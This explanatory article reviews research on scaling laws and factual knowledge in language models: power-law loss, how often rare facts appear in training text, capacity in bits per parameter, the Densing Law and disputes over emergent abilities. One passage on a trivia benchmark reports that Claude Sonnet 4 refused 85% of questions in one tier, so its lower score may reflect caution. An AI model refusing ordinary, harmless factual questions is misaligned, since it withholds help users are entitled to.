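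Pan and colleagues also made every person in the text equally common, and the power law disappeared. As model size increased, the loss barely moved until a certain size, then dropped steeply and levelled off, because frequency no longer determined which facts the model learned first. This suggests that the smooth scaling laws of real models depend on some facts being common and others rare.

### Power laws without rare facts

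Other experiments suggest that the loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't. Barkeshli and colleagues built a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links, and generated sequences by hopping from point to point at random. They trained small language models to predict the next point. No point was much more common than the rest, and neither the points nor the links followed a power law. Yet a power law fitted the loss much better than an exponential curve did, both as the models grew and as they saw more data.

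So a smooth scaling law need not come from a model learning a long list of facts one by one. It is less clear why Pan and colleagues saw no power law when they made every person equally common. One possible reason is the difference between the tasks. To predict a random walk, a model has to estimate probabilities, and those estimates improve a little with every example. Even estimating them by simple counting gives a loss that falls towards its minimum as 1/D. Learning a person's birthplace, by contrast, is closer to all or nothing.

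Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents have little to do with the data. The last step in a language model converts scores into probabilities. As the model assigns more probability to the right token, each further gain comes more slowly, and in their analysis the loss falls as training time to the power −1/3. They expect a similar exponent for size. One part of the loss falls in inverse proportion to the model's width, and another in inverse proportion to its number of layers. The parameter count N grows as the width squared times the number of layers, so if width and number of layers grow in proportion, the loss falls as N^(−1/3). How often different facts appear in the data would then change only the constants that multiply these powers.

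The Chinchilla exponents fit this theory fairly well. The original and corrected values for data, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of one third, and both values for parameters are close to it. Barkeshli and colleagues found less uniform exponents when they trained models on a series of increasingly simple imitations of English. The exponent for parameters changed steadily with the complexity of the text, while the one for data stayed near 0.5. On the random walk, the two exponents were about 1.03 and 0.75. The random walk is not a fair test of Liu and Gore's argument, because it has about 13 equally likely next steps and their argument concerns text in which the next token is often nearly certain. They also present their argument as a hypothesis that needs more checking.

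Models could still learn common facts first even if their scaling exponents had a different cause. But several theories predict much the same curve, so the curve is poor evidence for any one of them, and the order in which models learn facts has to be tested separately.

The quantization model may also overstate how much rarity slows learning. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two puzzles, one of which appeared a tenth as often as the other. The rare puzzle took only about twice as long to learn. The common puzzle dominated the early updates, but once the network had solved it, the updates came almost entirely from the rare one. This result depended on the training algorithm. In a simplified version of the problem, the most basic algorithm took about ten times as long to learn a skill that was ten times rarer, but developers train language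 models with algorithms closer to the one in the experiment.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

The most direct evidence comes from checking the training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) searched 2.1 terabytes of it and counted the documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions and search queries. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence.

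The count is approximate, since a page can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace. When the researchers read a sample of 300 matching documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% had something relevant. Searching for only one of the two names worked much worse. When a question's two names rarely appeared together, the number of documents mentioning just one of them did not predict whether a model would answer correctly.

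The largest model tested, BLOOM-176B, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. Size also helped. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B, which has 176 billion parameters, was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million.

These results support the idea that models learn more frequent facts first, but not the sharp cutoff that the simplest version of that idea predicts. A thousandfold increase in relevant documents raised accuracy by about 30 points, and the model still gave the right answer for a quarter of the facts with few relevant documents. Errors in the document counts must blur the cutoff somewhat. Some answers are also easy to guess, and a page that never mentions Dante can still help a model choose between Italian cities.

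The difficulty language models have with rare facts lies in remembering them rather than in the questions themselves. Kandpal and colleagues found that people given the relevant Wikipedia passage did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. Language models showed roughly the same pattern when the passage was in the prompt, so they could understand the rare facts when they read them.

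To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. Before the second run, they chose 100 questions from each range of document counts and deleted every document relevant to them, which removed about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, so accuracy on those could not fall much. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. That can't explain why accuracy fell more on questions that lost more documents, unless questions about common facts were for some reason more sensitive to shorter training.

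Kandpal and colleagues then asked how large a model would have to be to know rare facts. They took questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models against the logarithm of model size, and the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. Their introduction gives one quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters as an example of the size needed for competitive accuracy on rare facts. Their detailed analysis extends the line for search queries until it matches the accuracy of people or a strong question-answering system, which would take over 10¹⁸ parameters.

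Both figures are far outside the data. The largest BLOOM model is about 300 times the size of the smallest, while a quadrillion parameters is about 5,700 times the size of the largest, and 10¹⁸ is more than five million times its size. A straight line also can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The target is also demanding, because the people in the comparison could see the relevant passage and the strong system looked up documents, whereas the BLOOM models answered from memory.

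The extrapolation's biggest assumption is that only model size changes. Developers have also increased the amount of training text, from the hundreds of billions of tokens usual when Kandpal and colleagues wrote to over 15 trillion for Llama 3.1. A fact that appeared in 50 documents in an older collection may appear in many more in a newer one. Kandpal and colleagues doubted that this would help much, because increasing the text about fivefold usually gave small gains, and independently gathered collections tended to cover the same facts heavily. BLOOM-176B's accuracy rose by about ten points with each tenfold increase in documents, which is slow but does not require a quadrillion parameters. The extrapolation is better read as a warning that increasing size alone is an extremely inefficient way to learn rare facts.

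More recent models still show both effects. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of published works and some with fewer than 50. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 by whether its title, authors and other details matched a real publication. The main analysis covered the 16 suitable models, which had 1 to 405 billion parameters. An S-shaped curve based on model size and the number of works on the topic accounted for 60% of the variation in these models' scores.

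In three of the four families of models, ten times the parameters raised the score by about 0.22 to 0.24. Ten times as many works on a topic raised it by about 0.08. A larger model can therefore make up for a topic being more obscure. The test was fairly kind to the models, since they chose which references to give and could stick to famous ones. The number of works is also an imperfect measure of frequency, because a large field has more papers to know as well as more mentions of each. (*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) turns the relationship around and estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it gets right.)

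### How a fact is learned and forgotten

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model changes each time it reads about the same thing, which document counts don't show. They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open family of models, with invented passages mixed into the usual text. One passage described the fortieth government of Mars, which no model could have read about before. After every training step, they measured the probability that the model gave to key phrases from the passages.

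The probability jumped each time the model trained on a passage, then drifted down while it trained on other things. When the same passage appeared every 100 steps, each jump started slightly higher than the last, so the gains built up. A model would learn that Paris is in France this way, from many pages rather than one, because each page arrives before the model has lost what it gained from the previous page.

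Forgetting was quick at first and then slowed. Each time the number of steps since the last exposure doubled, the model lost roughly the same share of its original gain. Ten identical copies of a passage produced bigger jumps than ten reworded versions, but the model also forgot them faster, and by the end of the experiment the improvement was about the same for both. The model forgot much faster when it was trained on smaller batches of text.

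Chang and colleagues also found that their 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than their 1-billion-parameter model. But a model that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from a new passage than one that had trained on 170 billion. This held even when the researchers kept the learning rate the same, so smaller adjustments alone don't explain the result.

Chang and colleagues found no sign that training on more text makes a model learn new facts more easily. This is surprising because models trained on more text do know more, and background knowledge might be expected to help them learn new facts, as it helps a historian learn dates. They explain the greater knowledge by the fact that a model trained on more text encounters more facts, more often, though it learns each one no more efficiently than before. A larger model does learn more from each encounter.

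They also concluded that a model will never learn a very rare fact, however long it trains, if the gap between mentions is so long that it forgets each one before reaching the next, because the gains never build up. The quantization model instead predicts that only the total number of mentions matters, so a language model will eventually learn a fact that appears once in every ten billion tokens if the developer can find enough text.

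If Chang and colleagues are right, a developer who doubles the amount of text but keeps the same mixture makes no new facts learnable, because the gaps between mentions stay the same. The developer would have to change the mixture so that rare subjects come up more often, or use a larger model or larger batches. The evidence for a hard limit is indirect, though. Chang and colleagues estimated it by extending their forgetting curves to the point where the model would retain nothing, they tested only two sizes of model, and they noted that the limit probably varies between facts. For example, a model that has read about similar governments might remember the Martian one for longer.

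### Broad but uneven coverage

A lower loss usually means that a model knows more, and in more subjects, because every subject has some facts that people mention often and many that they seldom mention. A larger model learns more of the rarer facts in every subject. But the text that developers collect covers some subjects better than others. Whether a model learns a fact depends on how often that text mentions it, which is a poor guide to how important the fact is or how many people know it.

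*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys where the long tail lies, meaning the many facts that each appear rarely in the training text. Models can rank American holidays accurately by popularity but do much worse with holidays in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. They do well on standard bar exam questions but invent answers about local statutes and the procedures of lower courts. In one medical study, open models failed to predict about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt described the relevant symptoms. Models' knowledge of history also has gaps, particularly for places whose records were digitised late.

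Developers can fill some of these gaps by letting a model search for documents, but searching adds nothing to what the model has learned. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that, without search, larger models still do significantly worse on rare facts than on common ones.

Test scores can easily fail to show that a model has learned rarer facts. Most TriviaQA questions are about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so a model can do very well while knowing few obscure facts. Chinchilla was trained on 4.7 times as much text as Gopher. Under the quantization model, this would have let it learn up to about three times as many pieces, yet it scored only 14 points higher on TriviaQA. Both numbers could be right if many of the extra pieces were things that trivia questions don't cover.

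Common sense is harder to fit into this account. People rarely write down that a car is heavier than an apple, so this would be far out in the long tail if a model had to learn it as a separate fact. But in the quantization model, a piece's rank depends on how often it helps with a prediction, whether or not anyone has stated it. A general sense of how heavy things are could help with many sentences about lifting, dropping and carrying, so a model might pick it up early. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents only for factual questions, and left open whether the same relationship holds for commonsense reasoning.

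## How many facts a model of a given size can hold

A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, so its size must limit how many facts it can hold. Researchers call this limit the model's knowledge capacity and measure it in bits. One bit can record the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. Recording which of 200 equally likely cities a person comes from takes about 7.6 bits, because 2 to the power of 7.6 is about 200.

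### Counting bits in invented biographies

Nobody can count the facts in ordinary web text, because they are mixed with opinions, repetition and facts that follow from other facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using short biographies of invented people. A program chose each person's name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, then wrote the biography. Excluding the name, each person's details contained 47.6 bits of information. Because the details were random, a model could learn them only by memorising them.

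Allen-Zhu and Li used a model's loss on the details, ignoring the words in between, to calculate how much it had stored. A model that gives all 200 birth cities the same probability has stored nothing about where the person was born. If it gives the right city a probability of one half, it is one bit short of certainty and has stored 6.6 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify the city. Allen-Zhu and Li added up these amounts for every person and detail, included the bits needed to record which names were in use, and divided the total by the number of parameters. They also proved that a model with less storage than this total could not achieve such a low loss on randomly generated data.

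The researchers trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best stored about 1 bit per parameter. The models' depth and width made little difference. After training, the researchers could round each parameter to 8 bits without losing any knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

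At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, or the details of about 290 million of these people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks total 20.5 billion words, and believe these texts contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If they are right, a model small enough to run on a laptop could hold all that knowledge.

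Reaching that capacity would take a lot of text. The biographies are about 50 words long, so showing the 7-billion-parameter model 290 million of them 1,000 times each would take roughly 15 trillion words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 58 times as many parameters, on about that much text. With 100 exposures per fact, the smaller model would store half as much knowledge from a twentieth of the text. Real text can contain more facts per word than these biographies, but it repeats some facts millions of times and others hardly at all. Large models therefore probably store well under 2 bits of facts per parameter.

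Models store less useful knowledge when their training data contains a lot of junk text. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. At 1,000 exposures, the loss fell to a factor of 1.3. Starting each useful passage with a marker, similar to a website's name at the top of a page, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one, because the models learned which passages were worth memorising. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes a sharper effect in mixtures of biographies and web text, where a model may not learn a fact at all if its frequency is below a threshold, similar to the one Pan and colleagues found.

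A model can also store a fact without being able to use it. When each person had a single biography, repeated word for word, models could memorise the text but answer almost no questions about the person. When the wording varied, they could answer questions and even compare two people's birthdays. The variety took up hardly any extra capacity, since models trained on 40 versions of each biography stored nearly as many bits per parameter as models trained on one.

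### Why estimates of capacity differ

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured something different and got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They wanted to separate memory from general ability, because a model that correctly completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" may have seen the answer in training or may have calculated it. So they trained models on random sequences of tokens, which have no patterns to learn. As they added more sequences, the amount each model stored rose and then levelled off. The average limit was 3.5 bits per parameter when they trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added less than 10%.

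This measures how much raw text a model can memorise. The biography experiments count only facts that a model can produce when given a person's name, so their figure of 2 bits is the better guide to factual knowledge.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text. The models memorised particular passages until they reached their capacity. When trained on more text, they memorised less of each passage and relied more on patterns that many passages share. Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. It can't have memorised more than a small fraction of that text, so most of what it learned must be general patterns and frequently repeated facts.

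Measured capacity is not always 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same method with much smaller models and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. That was the most the models stored in the trials, and other training settings might have raised it.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (October 2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could memorise a given set of facts perfectly. They used random facts of the same form as "Paris is the capital of France", in sets of 45 to 49,920, and showed each fact to the model up to 40,000 times. The width the model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For large sets, doubling the number of facts added about 2 to the width. For the largest set, the model's single layer had 4,617 parameters, or fewer than one for every ten facts.

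This leaves out the embeddings, which is why it looks far better than 2 bits per parameter. Every person, place or thing in the facts needed its own row of numbers in the embedding table, which held 99% of the parameters in the largest test. With the table included, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest sets of facts, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result. The sets were tiny compared with what a commercial model learns, so the agreement may not hold at larger sizes.

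Basareh and colleagues also tested sets in which some facts could be inferred from others. In one set, every relation ran both ways, like "sibling". In another, a third of the facts combined two others, as "grandmother" combines "mother" and "parent". When the researchers tuned the training settings thoroughly, models could memorise such sets of 360 facts or more with fewer parameters than they needed for the same number of unrelated facts. With lighter tuning, they needed just as many. A model may therefore fail to use a pattern in its data even when doing so would reduce the number of parameters it needs.

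Smith and colleagues use superposition to suggest what happens to a particular fact as a model fills up, which these totals don't explain. Superposition is the idea that a model represents more things than it has dimensions. Each fact corresponds to a direction in the model's internal space, and the directions overlap, so recalling one fact causes some interference from others. Frequent facts have a stronger signal, and larger models have less interference because they have more dimensions. On this account, a model's rarest facts gradually become impossible to tell from noise, with no sharp cutoff. This fits the S-shaped curve that Smith and colleagues found for scholarly references, but they acknowledge that other explanations could fit it too.

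### What released models can recall

Experiments with invented facts use small models under ideal conditions. To compare models that people actually use, Bojie Li of Pine AI assembled 1,400 questions for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026, later revised). The answers are facts that nobody could work out, such as the year a museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist.

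The questions fall into seven tiers of obscurity, based on which of six models of increasing size could answer them. For example, a question is in the third tier if a model with 32 billion parameters got it right and one with 7.6 billion got it wrong. Questions that none of the six could answer are in the seventh.

Li then tested 93 open models, whose sizes are public and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounted for 91% of the variation between models. The gain was about 30 points in the fourth tier but only 7 in the first, where even small models did well, and 2 in the seventh, where nearly all models did badly.

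Capacity can grow in proportion to size and still raise the score by only sixteen points, because the test has 200 questions in every tier, while the world has far more obscure facts than famous ones. A model might learn ten times as many facts and advance by only about one tier. Allen-Zhu and Li give a similar warning about an ordinary test of world knowledge. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 63.6% and one with 7 billion scored 48.9%, but this does not mean that the larger model knew only 1.3 times as much.

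A model may not know every fact about a subject, even a famous one. For the most prominent places and institutions, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few say when it opened.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides parts of the network into many "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token, so the number of active parameters is much smaller than the total. In Li's test, the total accounted for 67% of the variation in these models' scores and the active number for 41%, which makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity while using 8.8% of their parameters at a time.

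Some of the difference may be an artefact, as Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) argued in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. Most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a measure that varies so little can't explain much of the variation in scores. They also pointed to the typical error when Li's method estimates a model's size from its score, where the gap is much narrower. The error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones.

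Sturb and LawrenceC found more serious problems in the first version. They flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because two researchers shared a name. The scoring also raised negative scores to zero, which inflated the scores of small models that guessed a lot. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that he and his AI agent had produced the work in about four days and that he had published it too early. The revised version removes 89 questions, drops the penalty for wrong answers and estimates 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The size estimates in general can be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction. Scores still rise steadily with model size after the corrections, and that trend matters more to the question of knowledge than the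 size of any one model.

The test also counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and the older model refused only 15%, so most of the drop may come from caution rather than missing knowledge. The test uses the answers of six models to sort questions into tiers. Li discarded the questions that a larger sorting model got wrong and a smaller one got right, about 15% of the total, which makes the link between size and knowledge look tidier than it is. Leaving each model out in turn and predicting its size from the rest gave nearly the same fit, so the six sorting models don't account for the whole pattern.

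### The Densing Law and why facts may be an exception

Small models have improved so quickly that size may seem to matter less each year. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured this improvement in *Densing Law of LLMs* using what they call capability density. If a model with 3 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 2.

To find the equivalent size, the researchers trained small reference models and fitted a curve that predicts their loss on test answers from their size. They fitted a second curve that predicts test scores from that loss. The reference models mostly did no better than guessing, so the second curve also used results from larger open models. Working backwards through both curves converts any test score into a number of parameters.

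Across 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024 matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from the previous September. The version published in November 2025 covers 51 models and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of about 11 in a year.

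The five tests behind the Densing Law cover exam questions, logical reasoning, mathematics and programming. Li tested whether recall of obscure facts had improved in the same way. He took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and estimated how scores changed with release date, after accounting for size. Scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which was too small to distinguish from zero, compared with the roughly 1.3 points expected if the Densing Law applied to his questions.

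He made the same comparison with scores that developers had published on four well-known tests. The table gives the monthly gain for models of the same size.

| Test | What it asks for | Models | Points gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual answers | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert-level science problems | 30 | 1.99 |

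Small models improved faster on tests that required more reasoning. Li interprets this to mean that better training can compress a skill into fewer parameters but can't compress an arbitrary date. Once a model has learned how to add, it doesn't need to store each sum separately, but it can't work out when one museum opened from the opening date of another.

Sturb and LawrenceC tried many variations of this analysis and found no rise over time in any of them. They noted that the Densing Law was never meant to cover the recall of rare facts, so the result limits the law's scope without refuting it. They also had doubts about the law itself, partly because developers have been training small models with more and more compute, so some of the gain in density may come from longer training.

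It is less certain that the flat trend shows models running out of room. If most models store well under 2 bits of facts per parameter, longer training could have taught them more. The extra text may have rarely mentioned the obscure facts in Li's test, which would fit the earlier evidence that text collections tend to cover the same things heavily. Newer models may also refuse to answer more often, which would hide some of what they have learned. Whatever the cause, a small model from 2026 recalls about as many obscure facts as an equally small one from 2023, even though it is much better at solving problems.

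### Spending a fixed budget on facts or on code

If facts take up room and skills compress, the best split of compute between parameters and text should depend on what the developer wants the model to learn. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* by repeating the Chinchilla approach with separate measurements for knowledge and programming. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and measured the loss on the correct answers to 19 sets of questions. Larger models trained on less text than the usual optimum did best on factual questions, while smaller models trained on more text did best on code.

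The training text was about 58% knowledge-rich documents and 20% code, which could have caused the difference. So Roberts and colleagues varied the mixture at the smallest compute budget, raising the share of knowledge-rich text from 22% to 85% in one series and the share of code from 11% to over 80% in another. Raising the share of either kind of text increased the best model size for the matching skill. But when the two shares were equal, the best model size was still larger for factual questions than for code. They suggest that facts are harder to compress. They used code as a proxy for reasoning, so the result may not extend to other kinds of reasoning.

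This is compatible with Chinchilla beating the larger Gopher on trivia, because Gopher was far larger than optimal. Roberts and colleagues found that changing which skills the loss measured shifted the best model size by over 30% at the smallest compute budget and by somewhat more than 10% at the largest ones. Those shifts are far too small to justify giving Gopher four times as many parameters as Chinchilla.

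A rough count of bits leads to the same conclusion. Even at 1 bit per parameter, Gopher could hold 280 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks works out at no more than about 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. If Gopher's 300 billion training tokens had held that much knowledge and never repeated a fact, they would have contained about 200 billion bits. Gopher had more capacity than its text could fill, so more parameters would have added little to its knowledge of facts, while more text could have added a lot. Extra parameters become more valuable once a model has trained on enough text to use its capacity.

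### Whether common sense behaves like facts or like a skill

Common sense seems to involve both stored facts and skills. For example, people know that a car is heavier than an apple. Ten thousand everyday objects make about 50 million pairs, so a model that stored a separate yes-or-no answer for each pair would need 50 million bits. If it instead stored each object's weight as one of 32 levels, the weights would take 50,000 bits, and it could compare any two objects on different levels, including pairs that nobody has ever written about. The weights are closer to stored facts, but comparing them is a skill that compresses well.

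Even the wasteful method would need only 25 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter, a tiny part of any leading model. Limited storage therefore probably isn't why a large model would lack common sense. If a model can't tell which of two familiar objects is heavier, its training text may have contained too little information about their weight, or it may have memorised examples without finding the general pattern. More parameters might help with either problem, but for reasons other than the extra storage.

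Models with 70 to 530 billion parameters scored almost the same on PIQA, the test of physical common sense. On Li's factual questions, a size difference that large would normally add about 14 points, so physical common sense does not seem to behave like the recall of obscure facts. But scores on the easiest factual questions also improved slowly with size, because most models already answered them correctly. The PIQA scores did leave room to improve, but flat scores alone can't show whether the models lacked facts or a skill.

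Comparing newer models with older ones of the same size could help settle this. The newer models should score higher on commonsense tests if common sense compresses like a skill, but about the same if it consists mostly of separate facts. Li's comparison did not include a commonsense test, and a rise in scores would have been hard to interpret anyway, because developers may have trained newer models on similar questions.

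Controlled training runs would give stronger evidence. Researchers could repeat the experiment of Roberts and colleagues with commonsense questions and see whether the best model size was closer to the optimum for facts or for code. They could also borrow a design from Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), who trained families of mixture-of-experts models for *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. Performance on memorisation tasks improved as total parameters increased. Reasoning depended more on having enough training text per parameter, and among models with the same training loss, those that used more compute per token reasoned better. If adding experts improved commonsense scores while compute per token stayed the same, that would suggest that common sense depends on stored facts.

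The most direct test would be to train models on text that reveals how heavy many objects are but never compares certain pairs, then ask which object in each of those pairs is heavier. A model that had only memorised comparisons would do no better than chance, while one that had learned how heavy the objects are could answer correctly. Repeating the test with models of several sizes would show whether larger models memorise more comparisons or learn more about weight.

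## Why a predictable loss does not give predictable test scores

People who pay for a large model want to know what it will be able to do, which they can't learn from a forecast of its loss. Researchers therefore usually forecast test scores in two steps. They first use a scaling law to predict the loss from the planned compute. They then convert the loss into a score with a second curve, fitted to the results of existing models, and this step causes most of the problems. The Densing Law uses the same two steps in reverse.

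### From loss to accuracy

The second curve is often logistic, which means that it looks like a stretched letter S. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, write it as

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, b is the score a model would get by guessing, and a is the most it can gain above that. L₀ is the loss at which the model has made half of this gain, and k, which is negative, sets how steep the curve is.

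Suppose a test has four options per question, with b = 0.25, a = 0.7, L₀ = 2 and k = −10 (invented numbers). As the loss falls from 2.4 to 2.2 nats, the score rises from 26% to 33%. A further fall to 2.0 nats raises it to 60%. A developer whose small models all have losses above 2.4 would see scores close to guessing and could hardly tell at what loss they will start to rise quickly. A small error in the predicted loss can also cause a large error in the predicted score. If the true loss is 2.0 and the developer predicts 1.9, the predicted score is about 16 points too high.

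### How the scoring rule shapes the curve

A test score can rise sharply even when the model improves gradually. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, explain this with a calculation. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

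| Probability of each token being right | Loss per token (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 59% |

Each row averages half a wrong token fewer than the row above, but the share of fully correct answers rises by about 5 percentage points at the first step and 26 at the last.

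Short tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.2 would produce the whole answer about once in 3,000 attempts. On a 100-question test it would almost certainly score zero, the same as a model that had learned nothing about the task.

Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Unlike the loss, a multiple-choice score depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. Suppose that, in the sentence about ice cream, scaling up the model raises the probability of the right answer, *freeze*, from 0.30 to 0.40, but raises the probability of *melt* from 0.20 to 0.45. The loss on the right answer falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but the model now chooses *melt* instead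 of *freeze*.

The researchers measured this effect in five families of models on twelve tests. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they considered only the listed options and rescaled those probabilities to add up to 1, the share fell to 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. To forecast a multiple-choice score, a researcher therefore needs to predict how much probability a model will give the wrong answers, which ordinary scaling laws leave out.

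### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones do not. It lists dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. Small versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, but the version with 13 billion parameters could do it some of the time. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing.

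Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it, and its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives a point only for an exact match, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. When the three researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, the jumps turned into steady improvement. When they kept the exact-match rule but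 asked many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also created jumps on purpose in image-recognition networks, for instance by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer fell as small models got larger, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they doubted that a lack of partial credit could explain every jump in scores, because some jumps occurred on tests where the model only had to pick an option.

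Later work found jumps in test scores that remain when the scoring is less strict. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports results on twelve tests for more than 30 models, all trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The pattern was the same when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer. But scores on trivia and on the commonsense tests HellaSwag and Winogrande improved from the start.

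*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results on longer sums fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also lists tasks on which scores jump even when partly correct answers earn credit, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

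A change of metric explains many of the reported jumps, but not all of them. It also helps less with forecasting than it first appears to. A person who asks for a phone number needs every digit, and a smooth curve for the number of wrong digits does not show when a model will get them all right. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, on a word-unscrambling task, the number of token edits needed to correct an answer was a poor guide to how often the answer was exactly right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claimed that some published examples of emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models can't have such abilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, that a claim of emergence should hold across different metrics, prompts and subsets of questions, and should come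 with evidence of a mechanism inside the model.

### How often the second step works

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often test scores follow loss in a simple way. They reanalyzed results from an earlier study of 46 tests. On 18 of them, or 39%, the score closely fit a rising straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. As the loss fell, scores on the other 28 got worse, rose before dropping, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend.

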